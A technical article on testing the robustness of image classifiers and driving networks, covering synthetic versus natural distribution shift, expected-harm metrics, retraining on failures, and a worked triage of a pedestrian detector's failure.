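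This argument assumes that the alteration didn't change the input's meaning. If a 5 is altered until it becomes a 6, a digit classifier should change its answer. Duan and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, to measure how similar BayesWarp's images were to their seeds. The similarity was at least 0.8 (out of 1) for 71.3% of the failures and below 0.6 for 7.3%. But CLIP may also give a high score to a 5 and a 6 in the same handwriting, so these scores can't replace a check of the labels.

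The number of failures is also hard to use. With 10,000 attempts per seed, BayesWarp found a failure for every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet seed on all four networks it tested. A result like this doesn't help a developer choose between networks.

A company that is about to install a network has a more practical concern, which is how much harm its errors will do. Let $p_c$ be the share of inputs that arrive under condition $c$, $e_c$ the network's error rate under that condition, and $h_c$ the average harm from one error. The expected harm per input is

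$$H = \sum_c p_c\, e_c\, h_c.$$

If fog affects 2% of pictures and raises the error rate on those pictures by 5 percentage points, it adds 0.1 points to the overall rate. Computed speckle might raise the error rate on the pictures it alters by 90 points, but it adds nothing to the overall rate if it never occurs.

This is the most useful definition of a defect because it gives developers a reason to fix one failure before another. Its weakness is that nobody knows all the conditions in advance. A failure on an unrealistic picture may be an early sign of trouble in a realistic condition no one has thought to test. How seriously to take such a sign depends on whether networks that resist synthetic changes also do better on real pictures that differ from their training data.

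### Do synthetic tests predict real performance?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 ImageNet classifiers on synthetic shifts, made by altering existing pictures, and on natural shifts, which are unaltered pictures that differ from ImageNet's.

A network that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on new ones too, so they adjusted for this. Let $acc_1$ be a network's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $acc_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is

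$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta\big(acc_1(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. If standard networks with 80% accuracy usually get 70% on the new pictures, one that gets 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs gathered to resemble ImageNet's. For effective robustness to PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger datasets was the main thing that helped, but not consistently. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend.

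The correlations are low partly because ImageNet-V2 contains mostly ordinary photographs, so resistance to noise and blur had little chance to help. There was also little variation to predict, since even a network that Taori and colleagues single out as a success was only 2.1 points above the trend.

Adversarial training was more closely linked to robustness on video. Networks trained to resist small perturbations lost less accuracy than expected between neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. However, ResNet-50s with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network without it, because the training lowered their accuracy by more than their greater steadiness between frames saved.

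Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that synthetic tests are poor predictors of performance in real conditions. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method they tried that improved results on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of 15 synthetic corruptions, also improved results on these photographs.

Other tests used different kinds of shift. One used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Another used Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. The training pictures came from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and the test pictures came from either the same countries or France. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 with different additions to its training.

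| Addition to training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | North American shops | French shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% | not tested | not tested |
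| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | not tested | not tested |

AugMix combines simple changes such as shifts and reduced colour ranges. DeepAugment passes each training image through an image-processing network after randomly damaging that network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero. Used together, they cut errors on renditions by more than ten points. None of the methods made much difference on images from France, where the buildings and shop designs are different.

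The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A synthetic test can predict how a network will handle the real version of the same corruption, as with blur and perhaps other changes in texture and fine detail. It predicts little about how the network will handle new places or new kinds of object. Even the evidence on blur is limited, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested only one real corruption. They showed that the same methods helped on both the synthetic and the real images, but a network's error rates on synthetic and real blur may still differ.

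### When the training data already contain the corruption

Those experiments mostly used networks trained on ImageNet, which contains few badly corrupted pictures. Many current models learn from web images, where blur and compression are common, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C from artificial distortions.

The LAION-C paper used FID, the distance between the image features of two collections, to check that its distortions were less familiar than ImageNet-C's. The distance from LAION, a collection of web images, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. The paper also points out that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar, because its strongest distortions were set so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than guessing.

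The choice of strengths also affects which failures count as defects. If people can't identify the object in a heavily distorted picture, a network that fails on it has done no worse than they have. But when stickers or geometric shapes covered the picture, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. The models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's, scoring between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures. A tester therefore can't assume that models and people will find the same pictures difficult.

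LAION-C separates models well. Among nine models trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other benchmarks of unfamiliar images. But a wide spread doesn't show which model will perform best in an unfamiliar real condition. To find out whether LAION-C scores predict that, someone would have to repeat Taori and colleagues' comparison using those scores and new photographs.

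Models can also fail on familiar kinds of input. Saxena and colleagues found that even mild glass blur lowered the scores of vision-language models, which learn from vast numbers of web images.

### From a wrong frame to a driving failure

In driving, one wrong answer may have no consequences. At 54 kilometres per hour, a car whose camera takes 30 pictures a second gets a new picture every half metre, so the network's next answer can correct the last one. But small steering errors in the same direction can add up until the car leaves its lane. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to let the network drive and see what happens. Researchers call this closed-loop testing.

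Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driver assistance systems. One labels every pixel of the scene as road, vehicle and so on, and the other keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. Every kind of image change they tried caused failures, both in the networks' individual outputs and in simulated driving. This is less alarming given that the strongest changes left the scene barely understandable to the researchers themselves. The strength at which each system starts to fail is more informative than the fact that it fails.

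The tool described in *PerturbationDrive* can find the strength at which an image change makes the car fail. It intercepts each frame from the simulator's camera, alters it and passes it to the driving system. It starts with a mild version of the change and increases the strength until the car fails or no stronger setting is left. A failure is an event such as a collision or leaving the lane.

The developers ran 2,450 simulated drives to rank 49 kinds of image change by their effect, testing each at five strengths on ten roads. They first confirmed that the network could complete every road with unaltered images. Without this control, a tester might blame fog for a crash that a sharp bend would have caused anyway. The tool can also search for dangerous combinations of road shape, image change and strength, because a car that copes with fog on a straight road may not cope with it on a bend.

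A simulated crash is better evidence of danger than a wrong answer on one image, but the developer still has to confirm it with real footage or on a test track. These tests alter only the camera images, so drawing rain over a frame does not make the simulated road slippery or change how other drivers behave.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers often add the failing images, with correct labels, to the training set and train the network further. The papers on the early testing tools all reported gains from this. Pei and colleagues improved the accuracy of MNIST networks by up to 3% with images from DeepXplore, and Guo and colleagues gained up to 1.8% with 114 images from DLFuzz. Tian and colleagues nearly halved one driving network's steering error in artificial fog by training it on DeepTest's images.

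The first two figures are best cases. Further training can also improve a network even without new images, so a developer should train a second copy of it on the original data for the same amount of time and compare the two.

Wrong labels are another danger. Retraining on altered digits without rechecking their labels might teach the network that some 6s are 5s. Pei and colleagues labelled DeepXplore's images automatically by taking the majority answer of several networks, which saves time but repeats any mistake that most of those networks make.

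The choice of failures matters too. Duan and colleagues trained networks for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data, with 1,000 failures from BayesWarp. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by 0.44 points for an MNIST network, 0.41 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.74 for an ImageNet network. When they trained with images from AutoAttack, a collection of strong adversarial attacks, that accuracy fell by 2.03, 2.27 and 1.64 points. AutoAttack's images were much further from the original data by FID, a measure of the difference between two sets of images. They didn't include a copy trained without failures, and they measured accuracy only on ordinary images, so the gains don't show that the networks became less sensitive or coped better with real conditions.

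Retraining a network on a distortion usually works well against that distortion. Li and colleagues trained a large vision model on more than 336,000 pictures with LAION-C's distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They did this to show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects, and they warn against training on these distortions to improve general robustness.

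Training on unrealistic images can still improve performance on real ones. DeepAugment produces images unlike any a camera would, yet Hendrycks and colleagues got their lowest error rate on real blurry photographs by combining it with AugMix. Speckle noise, which is closer to a real camera fault, helped much less with renditions. In these experiments, the variety of the training changes seems to have mattered more than their realism. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that training on common image changes helped driving systems adapt to new environments and weather.

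Adversarial training has a worse record on inputs unlike the attacks it trains on. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, it raised the error rate on renditions by nearly five percentage points and more than tripled it on ordinary photographs. Gilmer and colleagues also note that the best defences against small perturbations do not seem to protect against other kinds of attack.

A developer who retrains the network should set aside three groups of pictures to check the result: failures generated from seeds that were not used to make the new training images, ordinary test pictures, and real photographs of the condition that matters. If only the first group improves, the network has probably learned to handle the test tool's changes and little else.

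### Triage for one failing image

Suppose a campus shuttle uses a pedestrian detector. A test tool darkens a photograph and adds motion blur, and the detector no longer finds the person in it. The tester can work through the following questions and stop once they know what the failure means and what to do with it.

1. **Does the failure survive in the complete system?** Save the picture as an ordinary image file and run it through the same resizing and compression as a camera picture. Image files store whole-number pixel values, so rounding can remove a very small computed change. If the failure disappears, close the case unless an attacker could send values directly to the network.
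2. **Is the picture valid?** Show it to several people without the seed's label or the network's answer. If they can't tell whether there is a person in it, discard it and lower the limit on the change.
3. **Is the label still correct?** If people agree on a different label, replace the old one and judge the network's answer again. If they also disagree with the label on the seed, correct the dataset.
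4. **Could the picture arise in use?** Ask people who know the site, and look for similar pictures in the camera's records. If it could, estimate how often and how much harm an error would cause. If only an attacker could produce it, work out whether the attacker has an easier method and defend against that first. If neither applies, make the nearest realistic version, such as measured sensor noise in place of computed noise. If the network handles several realistic versions, record the failure and move on.
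5. **What caused it?** Use the checks in the table. More than one cause may apply.

| Check | Result | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add only the artifact, such as black corners | Still fails | The test tool | Correct the tool and recheck its other failures |
| Make the same change to 200 other seeds | Many fail | General weakness to the condition | Collect real examples and retrain |
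| Make the same change to 200 other seeds | Almost none fail | Something unusual about this seed | Find similar training pictures and check their labels |
| Change only the background | Still fails | Reliance on the background | Collect the same objects against other backgrounds |
| View the picture at the size the network receives | The person is no longer visible | Lost information | Use a larger input or a better camera |
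| Compare the file with the values that reach the network | Colours or position differ | Software bug | Correct the code |

For the background check, PerturbationDrive can restrict a change to the areas that influence the network most, the areas that influence it least, or a random selection of the same size. Comparing all three helps show whether the location of the change matters or only its size.

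Failures can also help find bad training labels. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, then used DeepXplore to make images that the resulting network classified as 1 and one trained on the correct labels classified as 9. They found 95.6% of the wrong labels by looking for the training images most similar to the generated ones.

In the shuttle example, suppose that the failure also occurs in the complete system, everyone who views the altered picture sees the person, and the camera's records contain similar pictures from winter evenings. Suppose also that the same change makes the detector miss people in 46 of 200 other photographs. The failure is then a defect that can occur in normal use, without an attacker. The developer should collect several hundred real photographs at dusk from the moving shuttle, retrain the detector on half and test it on the other half,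 with no person or stretch of road appearing in both. Until the detector passes that test, the shuttle should run more slowly after dark or not run at all.
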